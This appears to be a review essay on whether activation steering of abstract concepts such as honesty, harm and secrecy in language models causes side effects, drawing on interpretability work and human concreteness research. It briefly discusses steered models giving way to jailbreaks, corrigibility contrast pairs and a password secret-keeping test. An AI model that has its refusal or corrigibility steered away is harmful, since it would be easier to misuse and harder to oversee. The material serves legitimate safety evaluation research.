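# Abstract concepts and activation steering: whether honesty, harm and other values can be steered without side effects

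## Activation steering, abstract concepts and the hypothesis

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. An engineer picks a layer and adds a vector to the numbers the model has computed there. One such vector makes the model write more about weddings, and another makes it agree more readily with the user. Researchers have used the same method to try to steer honesty, refusal of harmful requests and moral values. Side effects matter more with these targets, since a vector that made a model more honest would not be worth using if it also made the model worse at arithmetic or easier to talk into something dangerous.

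One hypothesis is that the side effects arise because these concepts are abstract. Honesty, secrecy and harm can't be seen or touched, and explaining them soon requires talking about intentions, situations and other people. Perhaps a model handles such concepts with the same internal parts that it uses for reasoning in general. Steering "honesty" would then affect those parts too, while steering "bicycle" mostly would not. The idea is plausible, but it combines several claims and relies on more than one meaning of "abstract".

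### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how the layers communicate. Each token position has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which initially represents the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

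Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many signals must share those dimensions. Some overlap is therefore normal for any concept, whether bicycles or honesty. For the hypothesis to hold, abstract concepts must overlap more than this, and with reasoning in particular.

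A vector added to the residual stream can influence every later layer, because they all take the stream as input. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, found such vectors by running a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recording the stream at the same layer for both, and subtracting one recording from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead of one to average out noise. Each of their pairs repeats a multiple-choice question, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. In one question, the model must choose whether to consent to its developers' wish that it use more slang. Consenting counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction.

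The resulting steering vector is a difference of means:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Here "positive" stands for the activations on texts that show the concept and "negative" for those on texts that do not. To steer, the engineer replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and four contrast pairs gave these activations:

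| Pair | Positive text | Negative text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 3) | (4, 0) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (−2, 0) | (9, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 3) | (4, 2) | (−3, 1) |

The positive texts average (4, 2) and the negative texts (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). The pairs differ a good deal, and in pair 4 the first number changes in the wrong direction, so a vector built from one pair alone is risky. Suppose a new prompt produces h = (2, 2). With α = 0.5 the steered activation is (3.5, 2.5), well inside the range of the examples. With α = 2 it is (8, 4), and both numbers are larger than any the model produced on the eight texts. Later layers then receive an input unlike their usual ones, and the generated text may become incoherent.

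The effect of a given α also depends on the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model steering as a change in the prior probability a model gives a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for that concept. In their account, the two add in log-odds, and behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. A small increase in α does almost nothing on the flat part of this curve but can flip the behaviour on the steep part. Two concepts compared at the same α may therefore be at different points on their curves.

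### What clean steering requires

Steering is clean when it produces the target change, keeps the text coherent, and leaves other behaviours unchanged. A side effect is a measured change in a behaviour that the steering did not target.

Many evaluations check only part of this. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts steered replies into three groups: those that answer the prompt coherently and contain the concept, which count as successes; those where the steering was too weak for the concept to appear; and those where it was so strong that the model no longer answers properly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 on expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. A reply with full marks on concept and relevance but 1 for fluency gets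 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by producing gibberish that contains the concept. The harmonic mean doesn't measure the third condition, so Yang and colleagues run separate tests of knowledge, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness, and subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's on the same prompts.

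Researchers have to choose which "other behaviours" to check. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three things to preserve: general abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours under adversarial or otherwise unusual conditions. Their example is a model that refuses too much and will not explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering it to refuse less might leave its fluency, general knowledge and refusal of plainly harmful requests intact, but the steered model might still give way to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. Tests that cover only general knowledge would miss failures in the second and third categories.

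Yang and colleagues name entanglement, the sharing of internal machinery between concepts or abilities, as one possible source of side effects. Side effects are fairly indirect evidence of entanglement, however, because they can have other causes. An oversized vector can disturb a model whatever the concept, and careless contrast pairs can also produce side effects. For example, if the honest examples all happened to be shorter than the dishonest ones, the vector would encode brevity along with honesty.

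### Why reading a concept is not controlling it

Much of the evidence about concepts inside models comes from probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect whether some property is present from a model's activations. A linear probe learns a weight for each dimension, and those weights form a vector the same size as the residual stream. Adding that vector to the stream is an obvious way to try to steer the model, but it may not work even when the probe is very accurate.

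Part of the reason is geometric. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, borrow a distinction from neuroimaging between a pattern and a filter. The pattern, v, is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the difference of means recovers it. The filter is the direction along which a classifier can best detect the concept, and a linear probe finds it. The least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so it gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons.

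In the toy data, the first number has a variance of 9 within each group and the second has a variance of 1. Dividing each part of v = (3, 1) by the matching variance gives (1/3, 1), so the probe points along (1, 3), about 53 degrees away from v. The probe detects the concept better than v does because it gives more weight to the less noisy second number, but steering along it mainly pushes on that number, which the concept changes less than the first.

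A model may also hold information that it does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can succeed by detecting a correlate of a property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and that later layers may never use the property the probe found. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test that Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021. Researchers delete the property from the activations and see whether behaviour changes, then delete the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. Even a property that the model does use may affect the output through a different direction from the one the probe found. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of an invented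 country, where the direction that signals an unfamiliar country can be almost at right angles to the one that pushes the model towards declining to answer. Some information is also encoded nonlinearly in the activations. A more powerful probe can decode it, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that a single added vector is unlikely to control it.

The weakness of a difference of means is that it captures whatever separates the two sets of texts. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) consider a vector built from questions in which A means "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Steering towards C might push the model towards the idea of expected behaviour, or only towards the letter. They keep the vector fixed, reassign the letters and see whether the effect follows the letter or the meaning. Steering scores from multiple-choice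 questions need this check before anyone draws conclusions about a concept from them.

### Four things people call "abstract"

Studies that compare "abstract" with "concrete" steering targets often mean different things by the words. Secrecy can illustrate all four meanings.

| What "abstract" means | Less abstract | More abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Low concreteness | envelope | secrecy |
| Low specificity | trade secret | information |
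| Global style, not surface form | the word "confidential" in capitals | a guarded tone throughout |
| A disposition, not a topic | mentioning secrets | keeping secrets |

Concreteness is the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive with their senses, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate words. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) puts material objects at the concrete end of the scale and mental states, conditions and relations at the abstract end. Specificity is how narrow a category is, and it varies among both concrete and abstract words. For example, "poodle" is more specific than "animal", and "trade secret" is more specific than "information".

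Fan and colleagues grade 150 steering targets from surface form to global style, which are properties of replies rather than of individual words. Emojis and capital letters are low-level targets, asking a clarifying question is mid-level, and adopting the persona of a caring peer is high-level. The high level also includes "response mentions machine learning", which is a topic. A success rate for that level therefore mixes topics with personas and gives little information about words with low concreteness ratings.

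The distinction between a disposition and a topic matters most for safety. Suppose a developer builds a secrecy vector by contrasting sentences about sealed letters and hidden diaries with sentences about other things. The natural way to test it is to count secret-related words in the output, much as Turner and colleagues counted wedding-related ones. Now suppose the developer instead tests whether the model can keep a secret, by giving it a password, telling it not to reveal the password, and letting a user ask for it. A model that replies "I am guarding a secret password, and it is heron" does well on the first test and fails the second, while a model that changes the subject does the opposite. A vector for keeping secrets needs different contrast pairs from a vector for the topic of secrecy, and the two may point in different directions.

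Panickssery and colleagues chose dispositions as their targets, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, whereas most psychological work on abstractness is about words. "Abstract" therefore changes meaning when an argument moves from how people understand the noun "honesty" to how well engineers can make a model honest, and that step needs separate evidence.

### The hypothesis as a chain

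Set out in full, the hypothesis has four links:

1. People need more context and more knowledge of relations between things to understand abstract concepts than concrete ones.
2. Language models resemble people in this.
3. Steering vectors for abstract concepts therefore overlap more with the machinery that a model uses for general reasoning.
4. Steering abstract concepts therefore fails more often or has more side effects.

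The chain of four claims is weaker than it may seem. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance. The last claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to the other three, such as poor contrast pairs for dispositions.

Link 1 is a claim about people. *How we Learn Concepts* (2024), a teaching-oriented review, lists context and association among the ways people come to understand abstract concepts. Stronger support would be a finding that a surrounding sentence helps people more with abstract words than with concrete ones, or that people rely more on situations and other concepts when they explain abstract words. Slower recognition of abstract words would not be enough, because those words may be rarer or learned later in childhood. If the difference between abstract and concrete words disappeared when they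 were matched for frequency and familiarity, that would count against the link. Greater disagreement between people about what an abstract word means would be consistent with the link but would not test it.

A common explanation of the human difference is that concrete words are tied to sensory experience. A model trained only on text learns both "envelope" and "secrecy" from other words, which is a reason to doubt link 2 even before looking at any data. A probe that predicts human concreteness ratings from a model's activations would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model processes the two kinds of word differently. Better evidence would be a finding that changing the surrounding text alters a model's representation of abstract words more than that of concrete words, after matching for frequency and number of senses. Equal dependence on context would count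 against the link.

Testing link 3 requires defining "general reasoning machinery" before measuring any overlap. One workable definition is the set of directions or components that a model relies on across unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. Small angles between those directions and the abstract vectors would suggest overlap, but deletion would be more informative. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) interprets non-selective damage, where removing a piece of information hurts control tasks as much as the target task, as a sign that the information is entangled with general capacity. The link would gain real support if deleting abstract concepts caused more of this damage than deleting the same number of directions for concrete concepts. Equal damage from both would count against it.

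Reasoning scores may fall under steering because the model is producing garbled text, since *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that incoherent replies also tend to be wrong. A lower score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of a specific tie between the steered concept and reasoning.

Link 4 is too easy to confirm because it joins two outcomes with an "or". A concept that needs a high steering strength would support it, and so would one that damages a model's mathematics, though these are different failures. Fair tests would count them separately and use one meaning of "abstract" at a time. They would also compare side effects at strengths that produce the same amount of target change, because a vector that does nothing has no side effects. Concept injection, in which researchers add a word's vector while asking the model whether it notices an inserted thought, is only partly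 relevant to this link, since naming a word is not the same as acting on it.

Controls matter here too, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds of comparison vector. The first has the same length as the steering vector, to show the effect of size alone. The second comes from the same texts with the positive and negative labels shuffled. The third disturbs the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector does. Link 4 would have good support if abstract vectors did more collateral damage than concrete ones even against such controls. If they did no more, or if concrete targets turned out harder to steer, link 4 would be wrong as a general rule.

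The step from link 3 to link 4, that overlap causes the side effects, still has to be shown. A study would have to measure the overlap first and then check whether it predicts which behaviours change. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) shows one way to do this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. It compares how far two concepts share a path through the network with how much steering towards one makes the other's words more likely. The same comparison between abstract vectors and reasoning tasks would test the step directly. If the side effects were unrelated to the measured overlap, that would point to some other cause, even if they were common.

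## How people represent abstract and concrete concepts

People usually recognise, remember and understand concrete words such as "butterfly" more quickly or accurately than abstract words such as "tolerance". Psychologists call this the concreteness effect. Their attempts to explain it provide most of the evidence on link 1 of the hypothesis, the claim that people need more context and more knowledge of relations to understand abstract concepts. The evidence on context is fairly good, but most of it comes from experiments on isolated words, and very little of it concerns reasoning.

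### How researchers measure concreteness

Many English-language studies take their ratings from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. More than 4,000 people in the United States scored words online from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions described a concrete word as one whose meaning people can experience through their senses or actions, which makes it easiest to explain by pointing or demonstrating. To explain "sweet", you could give someone sugar. Abstract words, such as "justice", are easiest to explain with other words. Most words received at least 25 ratings, and the researchers kept the 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85 per cent of raters knew.

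| Word | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| banana | 5.00 |
| accordion | 4.86 |
| sailing | 4.17 |
| atom | 3.34 |
| account | 3.08 |
| loving | 1.73 |
| religion | 1.71 |
| accountability | 1.55 |
| equality | 1.41 |
| deafening | 1.41 |

"Accountability" and "equality", which are similar in kind to honesty, are near the bottom of the scale. The ratings are also stable, correlating at 0.92 with those in an older database for the 3,935 words that appear in both. The Toronto norms of 1982, cited by Bonin et al. (2018), show the same pattern for everyday objects and religious ideas, with "table" scoring 6.8 out of 7 and "heaven" 2.5.

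It is less clear what the ratings measure. "Loving" scores far below "sailing", although presumably more people have experienced love than sailed. Brysbaert and colleagues told raters to consider all the senses, but in practice "concrete" mostly means visible or touchable. The scores correlated at 0.45 with how strongly people see a thing, 0.41 with how strongly they feel it by touch, and −0.26 with how strongly they hear it. "Deafening", for example, scores as low as "equality", even though people can hear deafening noise.

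Pollock (2017) showed that for nearly every word in the middle of the concreteness scale, the mean score doesn't match the judgements people made. "Account", for example, has a mean of 3.08 and a standard deviation of 1.52, compared with 0.59 for "accordion", which suggests that some raters thought of one meaning and some of another. *Beyond concreteness* (2025) lists "game" and "side" as other words that divide raters in this way. An experiment that splits words into "abstract" and "concrete" at the midpoint will therefore put many ambiguous words in each group.

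### How large the concreteness effect is

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. *Differential Impact of Emotion on Semantic Processing of Abstract and Concrete Words* (Pauligk, Kotz and Kanske, 2019) tested 48 people on 240 German nouns. They answered 8 milliseconds sooner on average for concrete nouns than for abstract ones (383 against 392) and made fewer errors (3.5 against 5.7 per cent). Participants had to wait for a signal before answering, which probably hid some of the difference in speed. *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task* (Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi, 2025) used no such delay and still found only a small difference among 43 Italian speakers. Answers were about 7 milliseconds faster for each extra point on a five-point concreteness scale,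 but this difference was not statistically significant.

The effect is much larger in tasks that require people to think about meaning. When Lamarra and colleagues asked 44 students to sort the same words into concrete and abstract, each extra point of concreteness went with answers 73 milliseconds faster. Sorting by concreteness may exaggerate its importance, but a synonym task avoids that problem. In *Corroborating behavioral evidence for the interplay of representational richness and semantic control*, Bechtold, Bellebaum and colleagues (2021) showed German speakers a word such as "butterfly" and asked whether "moth", "volcano" or "gym" was closest in meaning. People answered roughly a quarter of a second faster for concrete words.

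Brain activity can also reflect a word's concreteness when the task doesn't require people to judge it. Montefinese, Visalli and colleagues (2025), in *Fine‐Grained Concreteness Effects on Word Processing and Representation Across Three Tasks*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people judged Italian words as concrete or abstract, as positive or negative, or by grammatical gender. The effect of concreteness on reaction times varied with the task, but from 450 milliseconds after a word appeared, the pattern of activity carried information about its concreteness in all three tasks. As with a probe on a language model, finding this information doesn't show how the brain uses it.

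### Images, contexts and competing meanings

Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory explains the effect by proposing that people have a verbal system and an imagery system. "Butterfly" activates a word and a picture, whereas "tolerance" activates only a word, which leaves fewer ways to reach or remember its meaning. Paivio's main early evidence came from paired-associate learning, in which people study pairs of words and later try to recall one when shown the other. Mkrtychian, Blagovechtchenski and colleagues (2019), in *Concrete vs. Abstract Semantics*, call the article on this work a landmark and list later experiments in which people remembered, recognised and learned concrete words more easily.

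Connell and Lynott (2012) found support for the sensory part of this account. They took ratings of how strongly people experience a thing through each sense and used the highest one. This rating was better than concreteness or ease of imagining at predicting how quickly and accurately people recognised words and read them aloud. But dual coding gives little support to the steering hypothesis. In this theory, abstract words lack the sensory code but share the verbal code with concrete words, which doesn't imply that abstract words depend more on reasoning.

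Paula Schwanenflugel and colleagues attributed the difficulty to context instead. People find it harder to think of a situation that fits an abstract word than one that fits a concrete word, and ratings of this difficulty predicted reading and lexical decision times better than concreteness did. When the researchers supplied similar amounts of context for both kinds of word, the concreteness effect disappeared. Link 1 depends on this result more than any other, but the result hasn't held up well. In a later replication that Bechtold and colleagues describe, context removed the effect only if the researchers did not control for word familiarity.

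Bechtold and colleagues then ran two tests of the idea themselves, with 55 and 83 adults. Participants read two short sentences before each synonym question. For "tolerance", the helpful pair was about opposing racism, and an irrelevant pair in the second experiment was about risking an injury. The helpful sentences in the first experiment ended with the word itself, so repetition alone could have sped people up, and the researchers rewrote the sentences without the word for the second experiment. The gaps below are double the published regression coefficients, because each coefficient measures half the difference between two conditions.

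| Difference in reaction time | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract minus concrete, after irrelevant sentences | 267 ms | 284 ms |
| Abstract minus concrete, after helpful sentences | 205 ms | 251 ms |
| Time that helpful sentences saved on concrete words | 128 ms | 57 ms |
| Time that helpful sentences saved on abstract words | 190 ms | 90 ms |

Context helped more with abstract words, as link 1 requires, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap in the first experiment and only about an eighth in the second. In the main analysis, context did not improve accuracy significantly more for abstract words, perhaps because people got more than 90 per cent of answers right in every condition of the first experiment.

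The task may partly explain the gap that remained. Crutch and Warrington have proposed that people organise concrete words mainly by similarity ("butterfly" and "moth") and abstract words mainly by association ("wisdom" and "age"). If so, a test that asks for synonyms favours concrete words. Their proposal is also the closest match here to the other half of link 1, the claim about knowledge of relations. But it began with the reading errors of brain-damaged patients, and Mkrtychian and colleagues point out that such case studies covered one to four people each.

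One reason abstract words need more context may be that they appear in more varied contexts. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* explains how Hoffman, Lambon Ralph and Rogers measured this property, which they call semantic diversity. They collected the passages in a large body of text that contain a given word. They then calculated how similar those passages were on average, using latent semantic analysis, which compares passages by the words that tend to occur together. A word has higher semantic diversity when its passages are less similar.

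Suppose a word occurs in three passages whose pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the passages are about much the same subject. Another word, whose passages have similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, averages 0.2 and so has higher diversity. In the real data, "spinach" has a low diversity score because it rarely appears outside passages about cooking and eating.

A word with many uses gives the reader more possible meanings. Choosing among them takes what researchers call semantic control, which selects the parts of a word's meaning that suit the task and suppresses the rest. Hoffman, Binney and Lambon Ralph (2015), in *Differing contributions of inferior prefrontal and anterior temporal cortex*, looked for it with functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 20 people during the original English version of the task that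 Bechtold and colleagues later repeated. Irrelevant sentences bring unwanted meanings to mind, so a region that performs semantic control should work harder after them. The same region should also respond more to abstract words if they require more selection.

The inferior prefrontal cortex, low on the side of the frontal lobe, did both. Parts of the anterior temporal lobe, by contrast, were most active after helpful sentences, which fits a role in storing meaning. Some areas of that lobe responded more to abstract words, others responded more to concrete words, and an area between them responded to both.

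Evidence from brain damage is consistent with this account. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (2018) describes 13 patients with semantic aphasia, which makes it hard to use word meanings appropriately and typically follows a stroke. The patients did markedly worse on words with high semantic diversity. This is stronger evidence than a scan alone because the damage comes with a loss of ability.

The main evidence against the account comes from studies of more natural language. *The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition* (2024) reports on brain activity while people followed stories. Before analysing the data, the researchers predicted that the semantic control network would become more active as the language became less concrete and more diverse. They found no sign of this, and suggest that the earlier parts of the story had already made the intended meaning clear. Diversity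 doesn't always slow people down, either. In *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing*, a 2025 review, people tended to make faster decisions about the meaning of words that occur in more documents, while measures based on what those documents are about gave mixed results. The extra need for control may therefore come mostly from showing words alone in the laboratory, and apply much less to abstract concepts as people normally meet them.

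### What the brain-imaging studies agree on

Individual imaging studies are small, so researchers pool them, usually by testing whether the locations of peak activity from each study cluster more tightly than expected by chance. Bucur and Papagno (2021), in *An ALE meta-analytical review of the neural correlates*, pooled 32 studies of single words, with 535 participants, to improve on a 2010 analysis by Wang and colleagues that had mixed single words with sentences and idioms. Del Maschio, Fedeli and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for the Concreteness of Abstract Language*, pooled 33 studies of words and sentences, and also looked for regions that both abstract and concrete concepts activate.

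| Analysis | Studies | More active for abstract | More active for concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 19 | Left inferior frontal and middle temporal gyri | Left posterior cingulate, precuneus, fusiform and parahippocampal areas |
| Bucur and Papagno | 32 | Left inferior frontal, middle and superior temporal gyri; left inferior parietal lobe | Angular gyrus, precuneus and posterior cingulate on both sides; left fusiform and parahippocampal areas |
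| Del Maschio and colleagues | 33 | Left inferior frontal and middle temporal gyri; smaller medial frontal and temporal pole areas | Left parietal, fusiform and middle temporal areas; precuneus; a small left inferior frontal area |

All three analyses link abstract words to the left inferior frontal gyrus, where Hoffman and colleagues expected to find semantic control. It was also the only region that remained when Bucur and Papagno compared only nouns, which is relevant here because "honesty", "secrecy" and "harm" are nouns. Nine of the 18 noun studies contributed to that result.

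Bucur and Papagno acknowledge that subtracting the brain activity for one kind of word from the activity for the other removes whatever the two have in common. Del Maschio and colleagues therefore analyzed each kind separately and looked for overlap, which they found in the left temporal lobe, the left motor cortex, the right parietal cortex and parts of the frontal lobe. In their view, people understand both kinds of concept with the circuits they use to perceive and handle the physical world, and abstract concepts differ only in drawing on more complex experiences. They explain the extra inferior frontal activity in the same way, noting that this region also helps represent movement.

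Their evidence for overlap is weaker than their evidence for differences, because they used a lenient statistical threshold to search for overlap and some of it could come from things any word task involves, such as reading and pressing a button. Still, the disagreement shows that the location of brain activity does little to settle its function. Hoffman and colleagues interpret activity in the inferior frontal gyrus as selection among meanings, while Del Maschio and colleagues interpret it as a trace of bodily experience. Neither group interprets it as general reasoning.

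Some patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe understand abstract words better than concrete ones, which suggests that concrete meanings depend on that area. The pooled scans instead link concrete words to regions further back. Poor signal may partly explain this difference, since ordinary functional MRI doesn't measure the underside of the anterior temporal lobe well. Hoffman and colleagues used a method that corrects for this, but most of the pooled studies probably did not.

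### Emotion, kinds of abstract concept and specificity

Some researchers have found the concreteness effect missing or reversed. When Kousta and colleagues matched abstract and concrete words for how easily people could imagine them and think of a context for them, people recognised the abstract words faster. Neither dual coding nor context availability predicts this result. Kousta and colleagues suggested that emotion was the cause, and that people ground abstract words in feelings and concrete words in sights and movements.

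Pauligk and colleagues found some evidence that emotion plays a special role in abstract concepts. People made errors on 6.7 per cent of neutral abstract words but only 4.7 per cent of emotional ones, while the difference for concrete words (3.7 against 3.3 per cent) was not significant. Emotion also reduced activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus for abstract words and raised it for concrete ones, so the supposed need for control isn't a fixed property of abstract words. But emotion can't be the whole explanation. Winter (2022) argues that emotional grounding fits only a small subset of abstract concepts, and that concrete concepts are more emotional than abstract ones when researchers measure abstractness without using concreteness ratings. Bechtold and colleagues matched abstract and concrete words for emotion in their second experiment, and the concreteness effect remained.

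"Abstract" also covers concepts with very different content. In rating studies, people associate abstract concepts with moral, social, emotional, temporal and numerical information, in differing amounts. Ghio and colleagues proposed treating words about mental states, emotions and mathematics as separate groups. One study in Bucur and Papagno's analysis used just two abstract words, "convince" and "arithmetic". A person thinking about arithmetic may well use circuits for calculation simply because of what the word means, so we could learn little from that finding about "honesty" or "secrecy". Lamarra and colleagues included equal numbers of quantitative, philosophical and social or moral words, but left comparisons between these groups to later work.

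Researchers can also easily mistake specificity for concreteness. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* (2022) treats the two as separate kinds of abstraction, and Lamarra and colleagues tested whether they have separate effects. They chose 120 Italian words in four equal groups: specific and concrete ("dromedary"), general and concrete ("mammal"), specific and abstract ("euphoria"), and general and abstract ("disquiet"). The two ratings correlated at only 0.29. In the sorting task, answers were 65 milliseconds faster for each extra point of concreteness, once specificity was taken into account, and 48 milliseconds faster for each extra point of specificity. The two effects added up, with no significant interaction.

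Lamarra and colleagues' specific concrete words scored 1.58 points higher on specificity than their general abstract ones, which by these numbers accounts for a gap of about 75 milliseconds. Concreteness accounts for about another 209 milliseconds. A study that compared only these two groups would attribute the whole gap to concreteness, although about a quarter of it comes from specificity. A steering experiment that compares "poodle" with "honesty" could make the same mistake. The effect of specificity will vary with the task, however. It was not significant in Lamarra and colleagues' lexical decision task, and an earlier analysis of about 40,000 English words found that people recognised specific words more slowly.

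### From semantic control to general reasoning

The evidence supports a modest version of link 1. People take longer to understand abstract words than concrete ones when the words appear in isolation, and a helpful context benefits them more when the words are abstract. They probably also have to select more among possible meanings for abstract words. The evidence for the claim about relations is weaker, and the study of natural stories gives some reason to doubt that abstract words require extra control in ordinary reading.

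This evidence falls well short of showing that abstract concepts share circuits with general reasoning. Semantic control is the process of settling which part of a word's meaning fits the context. Readers need it for concrete words too, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river. Arithmetic and logic puzzles also involve applying rules and keeping track of intermediate results, though they could still rely on some of the same brain regions as semantic control. To find out, researchers would need to test the same people on abstract words, concrete words and nonverbal reasoning problems, and check whether brain activity for reasoning overlaps more with activity for abstract words than with activity for concrete ones.

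On some trials in Hoffman and colleagues' study, people saw a number and chose the closest of three others. This task might have helped, but the researchers used it as a baseline, to subtract the effects of attention and general effort from the activity they were interested in. Comparisons with that baseline tend to remove activity from the mechanisms that link 3 is about.

Even a clear overlap would be inconclusive, because a scan averages activity over blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, and two tasks can activate the same block through different neurons. It would be more convincing if disrupting a region impaired both reasoning and the understanding of abstract words, but not of concrete ones. In 2019, Mkrtychian and colleagues found almost no brain-stimulation studies that compared abstract with concrete meanings.

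These findings are most useful for making predictions about language models. Semantic diversity is the best basis for these predictions, because researchers calculate it from text alone, which is also what the models learn from. If "justice" appears in more varied passages than "spinach", a model's activations for "justice" may also vary more with the surrounding words. Dual coding implies that any advantage that depends on imagery should shrink or disappear in a model trained only on text.

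The human results can't show whether these predictions are true. Much of the evidence consists of reaction times, but a standard transformer puts every token through the same layers, whether the word is "spinach" or "justice". No part of the model is known to correspond to the inferior frontal gyrus. Models also usually process words within longer passages, and the story study found no extra demand for control in that condition. Even a model that rates words much as people do could use a different process to produce its ratings, so the evidence for links 2 and 3 has to come from the models' activations.

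## How language models represent concreteness

Language models encode how concrete words are. Researchers can predict human concreteness ratings from a model's activations almost perfectly, and models even distinguish a literal window from a window of opportunity. Link 2 of the hypothesis also requires that models, like people, need more context and relational knowledge to process abstract words, and there is little evidence for this.

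A probe could detect a word's concreteness even if the model processed concrete and abstract words in the same way. Suppose one number in the residual stream were 3 for "envelope" and −3 for "secrecy", and every later layer did the same computation on both words. A probe could read each word's concreteness from that number without error. But the model would have no special circuit for abstract words, and it would use no more of its arithmetic circuitry for "secrecy" than for "envelope".

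### Agreement with people about which words are alike

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, collected human judgements without mentioning concreteness. Forty German speakers saw three nouns at a time, such as the words for "body", "face" and "figure", and picked the one least like the others. The 40 nouns used make 9,880 possible triplets, and each person judged 247. Any two nouns appear together in 38 triplets, and the share of these in which people picked the third noun measures how similar the two seem.

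The researchers calculated the same similarities from the word vectors of five models and correlated them with the human ones. The correlation was 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. Among transformers, it was 0.37 for BERT large, 0.24 for BERT base and 0.14 for GPT-2.

They then removed concreteness from the word vectors by predicting each vector from concreteness ratings and subtracting the prediction. Agreement with people fell by 20.6 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent for word2vec, whose correlation dropped from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling always lowered agreement by less than 7.6 per cent.

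Concreteness therefore matters more than these other properties, but about four-fifths of the agreement remains without it. The choice of words also favoured this result, because all 40 nouns came from a group with related meanings and an unusually wide range of concreteness, which left fewer other differences for people to notice. For BERT and GPT-2, Iaia and colleagues used the vectors that enter the first layer, before any processing of context, so the study can't show what the layers do with abstract words.

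A model can also hold information about a concept without using that information as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, feelings and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often.

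The same models did much better when rating nouns directly on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing properties freely.

### Which layers encode concreteness

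In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B represent concreteness across their layers. They prompted the models to rate how concrete a noun is on a scale from 1 to 5, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, and trained a small neural network to predict the noun's human rating from those activations.

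When the prompt contained only the noun, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with human ratings in all four models. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the prompt also included a Wikipedia sentence containing the noun. The ratings the models wrote were less accurate, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.70, so the activations contained more information than the answers.

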